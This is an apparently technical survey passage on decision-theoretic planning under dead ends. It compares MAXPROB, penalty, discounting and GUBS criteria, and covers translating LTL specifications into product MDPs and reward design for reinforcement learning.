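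MAXPROB ranks plans that differ in cost and chance of success, but only by making a strong assumption. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, explain when maximizing goal probability is the same as maximizing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The two always agree only if the agent gives every success the same value and every failure the same lower value. A MAXPROB agent therefore treats all successes as equally good, whatever they cost. Planning problems were usually defined this way. Haddawy and Hanks found that 55 of 67 papers from three planning conferences in the 1990s counted all plans that reach the goal as equally good.

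They propose adding a term for resources. In its simplest form, the value of a run is

k₁ · (value of reaching the goal) + k₂ · (value of the resources used),

and the ratio of k₁ to k₂ determines how much the agent will spend to succeed. Planners that trade success against cost mostly have this form, and they differ in how they value cost.

### A price for giving up

Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the traveller may miss the connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so a rational traveller takes the regular flight.

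fSSPUDE is a stochastic shortest-path problem (SSP) with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty D for failure. If the model simply charged D when the agent entered a dead end and then stopped the run, a dead end could have a lower expected cost than a state from which success is still possible. Suppose D is 100 and a state has one action, which costs 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the dead end's 100. A larger D fixes this state, but for every D there are other states with the same problem.

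Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up anywhere by paying D, which caps the cost of every state:

J(s) = min( D, min (over actions a) [c(s, a) + Σ (over next states s′) P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)] ),

with J = 0 at the goal. This is the same as adding a "quit" action to every state that costs D and leads to the goal. Every state then has a proper policy, so the problem is a standard SSP and the usual algorithms solve it. They don't need to find the dead ends first, because the value of a dead end rises to D and stops there. Arriving by quitting satisfies the equations, but it doesn't count as success when someone measures the policy's goal probability.

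In the delivery robot example, if each step costs 1, the expected cost is 3 + 0.1D for the detour, 1.25 + 0.25D for the shortcut, and D for quitting at the start. To minimize expected cost, the robot quits at the start if D is below about 1.67, takes the shortcut if D is between about 1.67 and 11.67, and takes the detour if D is higher.

The agent quits as soon as the expected remaining cost exceeds the penalty D, so the penalty limits that expected cost but not the actual cost of a run. Suppose each attempt at a task costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.001, and D is 2,000. The expected remaining cost is 1,000 after any number of failures, so the agent keeps trying, and about one run in seven costs more than 2,000.

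### How large the penalty must be

An agent with penalty D prefers the safer of two policies if D is greater than the extra expected cost divided by the gain in goal probability. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. One costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, and the other costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With D = 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second, so the agent may choose either. If D is greater than 4, it chooses the action that always reaches the goal.

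They state that every problem has a threshold for D above which the penalty selects exactly the same policies as iSSPUDE, their lexicographic criterion. This holds for goal probability but not for every tie. The earlier routes A and B both succeed with probability 0.9, and their expected costs over all runs are 9.1 and 10.1. The penalty gives them totals of 9.1 + 0.1D and 10.1 + 0.1D, so it selects A for every D. iSSPUDE selects B because it counts only the cost of successful runs. Above the threshold, the penalty breaks ties the way MCMP does. When the best policies are certain to succeed, there are no failed runs, so all three criteria break ties the same way.

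The threshold depends on the problem. Freire and Delgado prove that for any D there is an MDP in which the agent prefers a less safe policy. They construct it by making the certain route cost more than D. Kolobov and colleagues write that they know of no principled way to choose D, but that D is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem.

Their experiments support this. On all 21 problems they tried, a penalty of 500 produced a policy that was also optimal under iSSPUDE. The penalty method was faster than the two-stage method, and they checked whether this was only because the penalty was so small. A search that starts with an estimate of 0 for a dead end costing 1 per step needs D updates to raise the estimate to D. Raising D from 500 to 500,000,000 made the search take at most 1.5 times as long, because its heuristics recognised most dead ends and set their values to D immediately.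 When they switched the heuristics off, solution times rose by orders of magnitude.

A guess is less reliable when success is almost certain, because the gain in probability is small and the threshold is correspondingly high. The three plans have these expected costs:

- Cheap: 1 + 0.01D
- Careful: 100 + 0.001D
- Exhaustive: 10,000 + 0.0001D

The agent chooses the cheap plan when D is below 11,000, the careful plan when D is between 11,000 and 11,000,000, and the exhaustive plan when D is higher. With the penalty of 500 that worked on all the benchmarks, it would choose the cheap plan here, and with the penalty of 500,000,000 it would choose the exhaustive one.

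Unlike a MAXPROB agent, an agent with a fixed penalty D accepts only a limited extra cost for a higher goal probability. With D = 11,000,000, it would accept at most 4.40 in extra cost to raise the goal probability by 0.0000004. If the exhaustive plan cost ten billion, the agent would choose it only if D were above about 11 trillion.

### Discounting as a hidden penalty

Planners have also handled dead ends by discounting future costs. With a discount factor γ below 1, a cost t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. An agent stuck in a dead end that costs 1 per step then accumulates a total cost of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ). The discount factor therefore sets a finite penalty for failure, which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

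Suppose the dead end in the three-plan example costs 1 per step, starting one step after the action. Failure then has a discounted cost of γ / (1 − γ). As γ increases, the agent switches from the cheap plan to the careful one at γ ≈ 0.999909, and from the careful plan to the exhaustive one at γ ≈ 0.999999909. Very small changes in γ can therefore change how much cost the agent accepts.

As γ approaches 1, the penalty for a dead end grows without limit and the choice approaches that of MAXPROB, provided that all dead ends cost the same per step. If they don't, discounting can favour the less safe policy at every γ. Suppose policy A fails with probability 0.1 and its dead end costs 10 per step, while policy B fails with probability 0.2 and its dead end costs 1 per step. The average cost of being stuck is then 1 per step for A and 0.2 for B, so B has the lower discounted cost as γ approaches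 1. Freire and Delgado therefore add a reward for reaching the goal, whose size depends on γ and the problem, in their proof that a large enough γ favours the safer policy.

They also prove that no single γ works for every problem, for the same reason that no single D does. Discounting also reduces the penalty for late failures. With γ = 0.999909, being stuck in a dead end from step 10,000 onwards counts only 40% as much as being stuck from the start. The penalty therefore depends on when the failure happens and on the cost per step in a dead end, which a modeller may have picked without much thought. An explicit penalty depends on neither. A later section covers related difficulties with discounting rewards when an agent learns to satisfy a specification.

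### A bonus for success

Freire and Delgado wanted a criterion whose parameters someone could set before seeing the problem. Their proposal, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives each run the value

u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(C) otherwise,

where C is the run's total cost. The agent maximizes the expected value. The function u falls as cost rises, but it always stays between two limits, Umin and Umax. The dead-end penalty has nearly the same form, with u(C) = −C and K = D, but there u has no lower limit.

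Because u is bounded, setting K greater than Umax − Umin guarantees that the agent prefers every successful run to every failed one. Even the highest-cost success is then worth more than Umin + (Umax − Umin) = Umax, and no failure is worth more than Umax. Among successful runs, the agent prefers those that cost less. Under a dead-end penalty of D, by contrast, a success that costs more than D is worth less than quitting immediately.

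Wellman and Doyle deliberately avoided this stronger requirement because they considered it unrealistic to claim that an agent prefers every outcome that achieves the goal to every outcome that doesn't. Their definition therefore includes "all else being equal". In the concert example, the GUBS guarantee makes getting there at a cost of a billion better than missing it for free. The requirement fits tasks in which almost any cost is acceptable if the agent reaches the goal, but the agent must still decide how much risk to take.

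GUBS also limits that risk. Suppose policy A reaches the goal with probability P and policy B with a lower probability P′. The best case for B is that all its successes are free and all its failures get the lowest utility, which gives

P′ · (Umax + K) + (1 − P′) · Umin.

The worst case for A is that all its runs get the lowest cost utility, which gives Umin + K · P. If B is to be better than A, its best case must exceed A's worst case, and this simplifies to

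P′ / P > K / (Umax − Umin + K).

If Umax − Umin = 1, a bonus of K = 1 means the agent will never give up more than half of the achievable goal probability to reduce cost. Freire and Delgado compare two policies with goal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.89. If K is greater than 89, the agent always prefers the first, even if it costs a thousand times as much.

Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, call this guarantee α-strong priority: the chosen policy's goal probability is at least α times that of any other policy. They illustrate it with a traveller who is at home at 11 a.m. and must reach the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours with probability 0.998, and doing nothing never succeeds. A lexicographic criterion always selects leaving now. With α = 0.998, which corresponds to K =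 499, GUBS may select either departure but cannot select doing nothing. Of the criteria they compare for trading success against cost, only GUBS and α-MCMP, a variant of MCMP, can guarantee a chosen α above 0 for all problems. A penalty or discount factor guarantees no α above 0, because for any setting there are problems in which the agent gives up or almost always fails.

No finite K reproduces MAXPROB on every problem, because two policies' goal probabilities can be arbitrarily close.

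### Why very large costs stop mattering

To apply GUBS to the three plans, we use u(C) = exp(−0.01 · C), which is 1 at zero cost and approaches 0 as cost grows. Failed runs get a cost utility of 0, because an agent that never reaches the goal accumulates cost forever. A plan with goal probability P and cost C then has an expected utility of P · (u(C) + K).

| Plan | u(C) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.990 | 0.980 + 0.99K |
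| Careful | 0.368 | 0.368 + 0.999K |
| Exhaustive | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 0 + 0.9999K |

The agent chooses the cheap plan if K is below about 68, the careful plan if K is between 68 and 408, and the exhaustive plan if K is higher. If the exhaustive plan cost ten billion instead of 10,000, the agent would still switch to it at 408, because the utility of either cost is practically 0. With K = 500, the agent would accept a cost of ten billion to avoid nine failures in 10,000 attempts.

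This happens because u always falls as cost rises but never drops below a fixed value. It therefore has to flatten out, and the agent then hardly distinguishes between large costs and enormous ones. The lower bound also makes it possible to guarantee that every success is better than every failure. If all available plans have high costs, a GUBS agent behaves much like a MAXPROB agent. For example, if the agent had only the exhaustive plan and a careful plan that cost 1,000, a bonus of 0.06 would be enough for it to choose the exhaustive one.

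A gentler slope moves the point at which costs stop mattering. With u(C) = exp(−0.0001 · C), the exhaustive plan has a cost utility of 0.368 and the agent switches to it at K ≈ 690. If the plan cost ten billion, the agent would switch at K ≈ 1,099. Choosing the slope therefore requires knowing roughly how large the problem's costs are, although the bound on lost probability holds without that knowledge.

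A penalty limits how much extra cost an agent will accept for each unit of goal probability, but the agent may still give up any amount of probability to reduce cost. Under GUBS, the agent will give up only a limited share of goal probability, but it may accept any increase in cost to gain a little more.

### Remembering what has been spent

Under a dead-end penalty, the best action depends only on the current state, since earlier costs are the same whatever the agent does next. Under GUBS, it also depends on how much the agent has already spent. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, study the exponential case, which they call eGUBS. With u(C) = exp(−λ · C), an agent in state s that has already spent C expects the value

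exp(−λ · C) · V(s) + K · P(s),

where V(s) is the average utility of the remaining cost and P(s) is the goal probability. Past spending reduces the first term but not the second. The more the agent has spent, the less weight it gives to further cost compared with reaching the goal.

A GUBS agent becomes more willing to spend as its past spending grows, whereas people usually become more careful with money as they run out of it. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.01 and K = 10 has to choose among the three plans partway through a longer task. It chooses the cheap plan if it has spent less than about 192, the careful plan between 192 and 371, and the exhaustive plan above 371. An agent that has just spent 400 would spend another 10,000 to avoid a small risk that it would have accepted at the start.

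This makes the computation harder, because the planner needs an action for every combination of state and past cost, and there may be infinitely many. Freire and colleagues prove that eGUBS always has a past cost, Cmax, after which the policy stops changing. From then on, the agent is lexicographic, maximizing goal probability first and using the average cost utility only to break ties. With K = 10, Cmax is 371 for the three plans.

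Their algorithm, eGUBS-VI, uses this as follows:

1. Find the policy that maximizes goal probability and breaks ties by cost utility.
2. Calculate Cmax, the highest amount of past spending at which some other action could still be better.
3. Starting from Cmax and working down to 0, compute the best action in each state for each amount spent, using the values already found for higher amounts.

If all costs are whole numbers, step 3 covers every possible amount and the result is optimal. This was the first exact algorithm for GUBS. Freire and Delgado's 2017 algorithm required the user to choose a maximum cost and treated runs that had not finished within it as failures.

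### Crossing the river

Freire and Delgado compared the criteria on the small version of their river problem, a grid 100 squares long and five wide, including the two banks. The agent starts near the waterfall and far from the bridge, every move costs 1, and the current pushes a swimmer downstream on 40%, 60% or 80% of strokes. They tried many values of K, D and γ and recorded the goal probability and the average cost of successful runs.

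With K = 1, the smallest bonus that the guarantee allows, GUBS achieved a goal probability above 0.96 for all three currents, although the theory guarantees only half. For the two weaker currents, all the criteria offered similar combinations of cost and probability. For the strongest current, GUBS reached the goal less often than the other criteria at the same average cost, partly because GUBS doesn't minimize average cost. The gap narrowed when u was less steep.

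Freire and Delgado attribute the gap to risk aversion, but the exponential function they used makes the agent risk-seeking. With λ = 0.01, a guaranteed cost of 100 has a utility of 0.37, while an equal chance of a cost of 0 or 200 has an expected utility of 0.57, so the agent prefers the gamble. The 2019 paper calls the same function risk-prone.

For that paper, Freire and colleagues changed the river so that no route was certain to reach the goal. Each move along the bank had a 1% chance of dropping the agent into the water. They set K to 1 and λ to 0.1 and compared eGUBS with the lexicographic policy from step 1.

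| Length of bank | Criterion | Goal probability | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Lexicographic | 0.921 | 47.8 |
| 50 | eGUBS | 0.917 | 38.7 |
| 100 | Lexicographic | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 | eGUBS | 0.959 | 61.6 |

On the longer bank, eGUBS lowered the average cost by about a third but failed two more times per 1,000 attempts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens at the waterfall. If the agent is a person who drowns there, saving 32 steps hardly justifies the extra deaths, and the parameters that produced this choice were not based on the value of a life.

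Storing the optimal policies took a lot of memory, since the agent needed a separate action for up to 44 amounts spent on the shorter bank and 123 on the longer one. But a policy that changed at only five well-chosen amounts was almost as good. A greedy search added these amounts one at a time, starting with low ones, where past spending affects the trade-off most.

### Searching instead of sweeping

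The exact algorithm computes an action for every state and amount spent, including combinations that the agent will never reach. *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta* (Crispino, 2023) replaces the last step with a heuristic search from the starting state, and the resulting algorithm, eGUBS-AO*, is still exact. In tests on the river and two other domains, eGUBS-AO* could outperform eGUBS-VI when a good heuristic was available or the state space was very large. Otherwise, the simpler eGUBS-VI could be better.

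Both algorithms have to finish computing the policy before the agent starts acting. Crispino and colleagues' later method, UCT-GUBS, plans while the agent acts. Before each action, it simulates many runs from the current state, adds the cost already accumulated to the cost of each run, and scores the total with u, adding K if the run reached the goal. It then takes the action with the highest average score. The planner doesn't need a table of past costs because it keeps a running total of the agent's cost.

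However, the scores are only estimates. Crispino and colleagues conclude that the method can be a good alternative and is faster on some problems, but that its value depends on the problem and on how much time the agent has. Small differences in risk are especially hard to estimate. In 1,000 simulated runs, the careful plan has a 37% chance of never failing, in which case it looks at least as safe as the exhaustive one.

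## Turning a temporal-logic specification into a goal to reach

All the criteria so far define success as reaching a goal state, but some tasks have no such state. For example, a security robot may have to check a door repeatedly without ever entering a restricted area. This task never ends, and success depends on the robot's whole run. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes tasks of this kind. A planner can turn any LTL task into the problem of reaching a goal in a larger model, and then use the methods from the earlier sections.

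### Statements about whole runs

The modeller first attaches labels to the states, which are facts that are true there. For the security robot, let a mean "at a door that needs checking" and b mean "in the restricted area". An LTL formula combines labels with "and", "or", "not" and four operators that refer to time:

- X φ ("next φ"): φ holds one step later.
- F φ ("eventually φ"): φ holds now or at some later step.
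- G φ ("always φ"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The operators can be nested, and their order matters. GF a means that at every step a visit to a still lies ahead, so the run visits a infinitely often. FG a means that from some step onwards a always holds. The objective of reaching a goal is F goal, and "not b until goal" requires the agent to reach the goal without visiting b on the way.

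The security robot's task is "GF a and G not b". Researchers use formulas of the same shape to test learning agents. In one *SpecRLBench* task (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to keep visiting a blue zone and a green zone while never entering the yellow or magenta ones.

Each run either satisfies a formula or violates it. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run under it satisfies the formula. The objective is to maximize this probability and, as with MAXPROB, does not include cost.

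### Two routes for the security robot

Suppose the robot begins at Start and can take two routes:

- Route 1 leads to the Front Door with probability 0.9 and into the Vault with probability 0.1. From the Front Door the robot drives to the Hall, and from the Hall back to the Front Door. This circuit never fails.
- Route 2 always leads to the Back Door and then into a Storeroom, where the robot has to stay forever.

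Both doors have the label a, the Vault has the label b, and the other states have no labels. The robot cannot leave the Vault. The best policy is easy to see in this example, but a planner needs a procedure that works for any formula and any model. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues divide the standard procedure into four steps in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*.

The first step is to translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finite memory that reads the labels of each state the agent enters and updates its memory by fixed rules. For the robot's formula, the memory needs only two values, "fine" and "failed". It starts at "fine", changes to "failed" when the automaton reads b, and never changes back. Some of the automaton's moves are marked, in this case those that read a while the memory is "fine". The automaton accepts a run if the run contains infinitely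 many marked moves. This rule is called the Büchi condition.

**Step 2: build the product MDP.** Each state of the product MDP pairs a state of the original MDP with a memory value. The actions and probabilities stay the same. The example has six states and two memory values, so there are 12 pairs, but the robot can reach only six of them because its memory is always "failed" in the Vault and "fine" everywhere else.

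**Step 3: find the accepting end components.** The product has three end components: the circuit, the Storeroom and the Vault. An end component is accepting if it contains a marked move. Only the circuit does, because driving from the Hall to the Front Door reads *a*.

**Step 4: maximize the probability of reaching an accepting end component.** This is the MAXPROB problem with those components as the goal. Route 1 reaches the circuit with probability 0.9 and route 2 never does, so the maximum is 0.9.

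The reduction is valid because reaching an accepting component is both sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient because an agent inside one can almost surely repeat every move in it infinitely often, including the marked ones. Staying there forever is therefore a success, although staying forever in a trap was a failure. Reaching one is necessary because runs almost surely end up in end components, and only accepting ones contain marked moves.

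A simpler objective would lead to a different choice:

| Objective | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a again and again, never b | 0.9 | 0 |
| Visit a at least once | 0.9 | 1 |
| Visit a at least once, never b | 0.9 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for a single visit to *a* prefers route 2, which is certain to pass the Back Door, but its probability of satisfying the full specification is 0. Strictly banning *b* doesn't change its choice, because route 2 never visits *b*.

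This result holds only if the circuit carries no risk of b. If each lap had even a one-in-a-million chance of b, the circuit would no longer be an end component and the maximum would be 0. A later section examines this case.

### Memory in the policy

In this example the automaton only has to track whether the robot has failed. For the task with the blue and green zones, it has to track which zone is due next. If a corridor joins the two zones, a policy that fixes one action for the corridor always turns the same way, so the robot visits only one zone again and again. The product MDP contains the corridor twice, once for each memory value, so an optimal policy for the product can fix one action per state and still turn left in one copy and right in the other. In the original MDP, this policy chooses its turn based on which zone the robot visited last.

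### Why the automaton must not need to guess the future

The robot's automaton is deterministic because its current memory state and the label it reads determine its next memory state. Some formulas, such as FG a, have no deterministic automaton with the Büchi condition. FG a can express "eventually stay in the dry area forever". However long the robot has stayed in the dry area, it may still leave later, so no finite part of a run shows whether the formula holds.

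A nondeterministic automaton avoids the difficulty by allowing a choice between moves. For FG a, it can remain in a waiting state for any number of steps and then commit. After that, every step must have the label a, and every move is marked. The automaton accepts a run if at least one way of making the choices produces infinitely many marked moves. Given a complete run, we can look ahead to find the right moment to commit, but an agent in an MDP has to choose before it knows the outcomes of later random transitions.

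This can make the computed probability too low. Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova (2022), in *On Good-for-MDPs Automata*, give an automaton that accepts only two sequences: a forever, and a single a followed by b forever. It has one branch for each sequence, and the choice between them is made at the first letter. In their model, the first letter is always a, and then one of the two continuations follows with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Every run satisfies the specification, so the true probability is 1. In the product, the agent has to choose a branch before the continuation is known, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/3.

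*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a worse case. Its example automaton accepts every sequence of a's and b's, but only if the choices made in the automaton correctly predict the letters. When a fair coin generates the letters, the product gives a probability of 0, although the specification is certain to hold.

These errors always make the computed probability too low, because every run the automaton accepts satisfies the formula. They can still make the planner choose the wrong policy, since it may rank a good policy below a worse one whose runs are easier to predict.

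The traditional solution is a deterministic automaton with a more complicated acceptance rule, the Rabin condition, which lists pairs of state sets, one good and one bad. A run is successful if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Step 3 then takes more work because a maximal end component may contain a bad state while a smaller end component inside it avoids that state, so the planner also has to search inside the maximal ones. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), Rabin automata were until recently the default in probabilistic model checking, but they scaled poorly.

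### Limit-deterministic and good-for-MDPs automata

A limit-deterministic automaton has two parts, and the second is deterministic and contains all the marked moves. A run starts in the first part, must jump to the second to be accepted, and can never go back. In the construction by Sickert and colleagues, the jump amounts to a claim about which "always" statements inside the formula hold from now on, and the second part checks the claim. The product MDP gives the agent the jump as an extra action that changes the memory without moving the agent.

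For FG a, the agent drives to the dry area first. Once it is in a loop that it can follow forever without getting wet, it jumps. It doesn't have to predict anything, because by then whether it stays dry depends only on its own policy.

The same reasoning covers every formula. A run under a fixed policy with finite memory almost surely settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. Sickert and colleagues prove that inside such a set, each "always" statement holds with probability 0 or 1, so the agent can make the right claim as soon as it enters the set. They also prove that waiting until then does no harm, because the first part of their automaton tracks what the rest of the run must still satisfy.

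Both conditions are necessary. The two-branch automaton of Schewe and colleagues also makes only one choice and is deterministic afterwards, but it must make that choice at the first letter. Being limit-deterministic is therefore not enough to make an automaton safe to use in a product.

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the maximum computed from the product equals the true maximum satisfaction probability. All deterministic automata have this property, as do the limit-deterministic automata of Sickert and colleagues and some automata of neither kind. Schewe and colleagues prove that testing an automaton for the property is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and their algorithm for the test takes exponential time. In practice, planners use constructions that guarantee the property.

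*Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much smaller the extra freedom can make an automaton. The formula requires the run to visit a and then b exactly ten steps later, again and again. A deterministic automaton has to record which of the last ten steps contained a, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The paper's automaton has 11 states because it follows one occurrence of a at a time, counting ten steps and then checking for b. It can drop the count at any moment and start again from a later a.

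The agent may often follow the wrong occurrence of the pattern, but this doesn't matter because the same opportunities keep recurring once a run has settled into an end component. Even if the agent decides at random when to start counting, it almost surely catches the pattern infinitely often whenever the run contains it infinitely often.

### How large the automaton can get

The product can have up to N · m states, where N is the number of states in the model and m the number in the automaton. Removing one state from the automaton can therefore remove up to N states from the product, and N is usually large.

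In the worst case, m grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. As the automaton of Sickert and colleagues reads a run, its first part keeps rewriting the formula into the condition that the rest of the run must satisfy. A formula with n subformulas can produce up to 2^(2ⁿ) different conditions, which is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

No construction can avoid this blow-up for all formulas. Consider runs made of blocks, where each block lists some words of n binary digits and then repeats one word from its list. To check the last word, the automaton's state must record which of the 2ⁿ possible words the list contained, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of words. Sickert and colleagues express this condition in a formula whose length grows only with n², and prove that every limit-deterministic automaton for it needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states.

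The problem itself is equally hard. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) reports that it is complete for doubly exponential time in MDPs. For Markov chains, where the agent has no choices, it can be solved with memory polynomial in the formula's length. The doubly exponential growth comes from the formula, not the model. Once the product is built, steps 3 and 4 take time polynomial in its size.

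Formulas that people write are usually far from the worst case, and the model checker Prism has ready-made automata for the handful of most common properties. For less common ones, the choice of automaton can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Sickert and colleagues compared their tool with two that produce Rabin automata:

| Formulas | Limit-deterministic | Rabinizer | ltl2dstar |
|---|---|---|---|
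| Three conditions of the form "GF a or FG b" | 9 states | 198 states | ran out of time or memory |
| Four "again and again" assumptions that imply four "again and again" guarantees | 6 states | 5 states | 129 states |
| 359 formulas from earlier studies and random generation, total | 9,518 states | 10,616 states | 382,350 states |

On the large collection, the limit-deterministic automata had only about 10% fewer states in total than those of Rabinizer, the better of the Rabin tools. Each of these two tools failed on two formulas, so the totals are approximate. The reduction was large mainly for formulas with many nested or combined temporal operators.

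Newer methods shrink the automata further. Weinhuber and colleagues reduce a good-for-MDPs automaton in several polynomial-time steps. On one formula about message acknowledgements, this cut the number of states from 261 to 21. On the pattern of a followed by b, it left the deterministic automata at full size, and only a direct construction helped, producing 11 states. The direct construction works for formulas of the form "again and again φ", where a finite stretch of the run is enough to establish φ, and it replaces doubly exponential growth with singly exponential growth.

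### Finite runs and infinite runs

Many tasks have an end. For example, a robot that has to build an object is finished when the object is complete, and what it does afterwards is irrelevant. LTLf is a version of LTL that has the same operators but describes finite runs. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (Wells, Kavraki and colleagues, 2020) counts a run as successful as soon as some initial part of it satisfies the formula, because the agent can then declare the task complete.

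For a finite task, the automaton reads a finite sequence and ends in a final or non-final state. The planner therefore only has to maximize the probability of reaching a final state in the product, without looking for accepting end components. Wells and colleagues found that this direct method scaled better than translating the task into ordinary LTL and giving the agent an extra action for ending the run. The direct method's worst case is still doubly exponential, but it avoids the difficult step of making an automaton for infinite runs deterministic.

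The same formula can have a different meaning on finite runs. On an infinite run, GF a requires infinitely many visits to a. On a finite run, it holds exactly when the last state has the label a, because a must hold at or after every step, including the last. The security robot could therefore take route 2, stop at the Back Door and satisfy "GF a and G not b" with probability 1, compared with 0.9 on route 1. A modeller who writes the formula for an endless patrol and gives it to a tool for finite runs gets the wrong route, even if the tool works correctly.

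De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, connect the two settings by applying a finite-run property to the initial parts of an infinite run. The property can hold for:

| Initial parts | Example |
|---|---|
| at least one | visit a at least once |
| all | never enter b |
| infinitely many | visit a again and again |
| all but finitely many | eventually stay at a forever |

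Every LTL formula is equivalent to some combination of these four types using "and", "or" and "not". Only "at least one" gives a plain goal state, where the agent can stop. The others depend on what the agent does forever, so it has to keep acting after it enters an accepting component. De Giacomo and colleagues use the classification to build smaller automata for finite runs, which are easier to construct, and then combine them into a single good-for-MDPs automaton.

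### Choosing the cheapest among the best policies

Two policies can both maximize the probability of satisfying a specification and still have very different costs. For a finite-run specification, the two-stage method for the lexicographic criterion applies unchanged to the product.

For an infinite-run specification, the same method can find the lowest-cost way to reach an accepting component. However, the robot keeps incurring cost after it arrives, so its total cost is infinite under every policy that satisfies the formula. The planner needs a different measure of cost inside the component.

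Minimizing the average cost per step can favor a robot that rests longer and longer between laps. Suppose a lap of the circuit takes two steps and costs 2, and the robot can rest in the Hall for free. If it rests N steps in each lap, its average cost is 2 / (N + 2) per step, which falls as N grows. Resting forever would cost nothing but violate the specification. If the robot instead doubled its rest after every lap, its average cost would fall towards 0 while it still visited the door infinitely often, so it would satisfy the formula with the same probability as a robot that never rested.

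Discounted cost created a similar incentive to keep waiting. Measuring the average cost per visit to the door removes the incentive, because each visit costs 2 however long the robot rests. The modeller can also put a deadline into the specification, such as "always visit a within the next eight steps". Resting too long then violates the specification, but the automaton must count the steps since the last visit, which makes it larger.

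## Learning to satisfy a specification from rewards

A planner needs the model's transition probabilities to find accepting end components and compute the chance of reaching them. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't have this model. It acts, observes the next state, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. It can still use the automaton, which depends only on the formula. After each step, the agent reads the labels of its new state and updates the automaton's memory, so it moves through the product MDP without building it.

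The designer has to decide which steps earn a reward and how much to discount later rewards. Several natural choices lead the agent to a policy that satisfies the specification less often than the best policy would.

Q-learning, a common algorithm, shows where these choices enter. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After a step that yields a reward r and leads to a state s′, it updates the estimate:

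Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max (over actions a′) Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and usually shrinks over time, and γ is the discount factor. The update resembles value iteration, but it uses the observed next state instead of averaging over all possible next states, so the agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

### What ordinary discounting teaches

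The simplest specification is reaching a goal, which can be rewarded with 1 on arrival. Suppose a short route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a dead end, while a sure route always reaches it in k steps. With discount factor γ, the short route is worth 0.9 · γ and the sure route γᵏ, so the agent learns the sure route only if γᵏ⁻¹ is greater than 0.9.

With γ = 0.99, this holds only if k is at most 11. The sure route is worth 0.895 at 11 steps and 0.886 at 12, while the short route is worth 0.891. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the limit to 106 steps, but every γ below 1 has some limit.

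The limit tightens as the short route gets safer. If the short route succeeds with probability 0.999, an agent with γ = 0.99 rejects a sure route of two steps, because the extra step reduces the reward by 1% and the added safety increases it by only 0.1%. A discounting agent therefore accepts almost no delay to remove a tiny risk, whereas a MAXPROB agent would accept any delay.

Tasks that never end bring a second problem. The obvious reward is 1 for every accepting step, meaning a step on which the automaton makes a marked move. But discounting then favours policies that collect accepting steps quickly. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two actions:

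- Action A leads for certain to a loop in which every second step is accepting.
- Action B leads with probability p to a loop in which every step is accepting, and otherwise to a dead end.

A is worth 1 / (1 − γ²) and B is worth p / (1 − γ), so the agent prefers B whenever p is greater than 1 / (1 + γ). With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, B is worth 90 and A about 50, so the agent takes a 10% risk of failure when it could be certain of success. Raising γ makes this worse because it lowers the threshold for p towards 1/2. Voloshin and colleagues write that every discount factor fails once p exceeds 1/2. This is a slight overstatement, since by their own formula the agent chooses correctly at p = 0.9 if γ is below 1/9. But an agent with so small a γ would ignore almost everything more than a few steps away.

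### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

The first attempt to compute rewards from an automaton used the Rabin condition, with its pairs of good and bad sets. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, defined a separate reward for each pair, with a gain R₊ for a step in the good set, a loss R₋ for a step in the bad set, and 0 otherwise. They claimed that their method finds a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1 if one exists, provided that the pair is suitable, the ratio of R₋ to R₊ is large enough, and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

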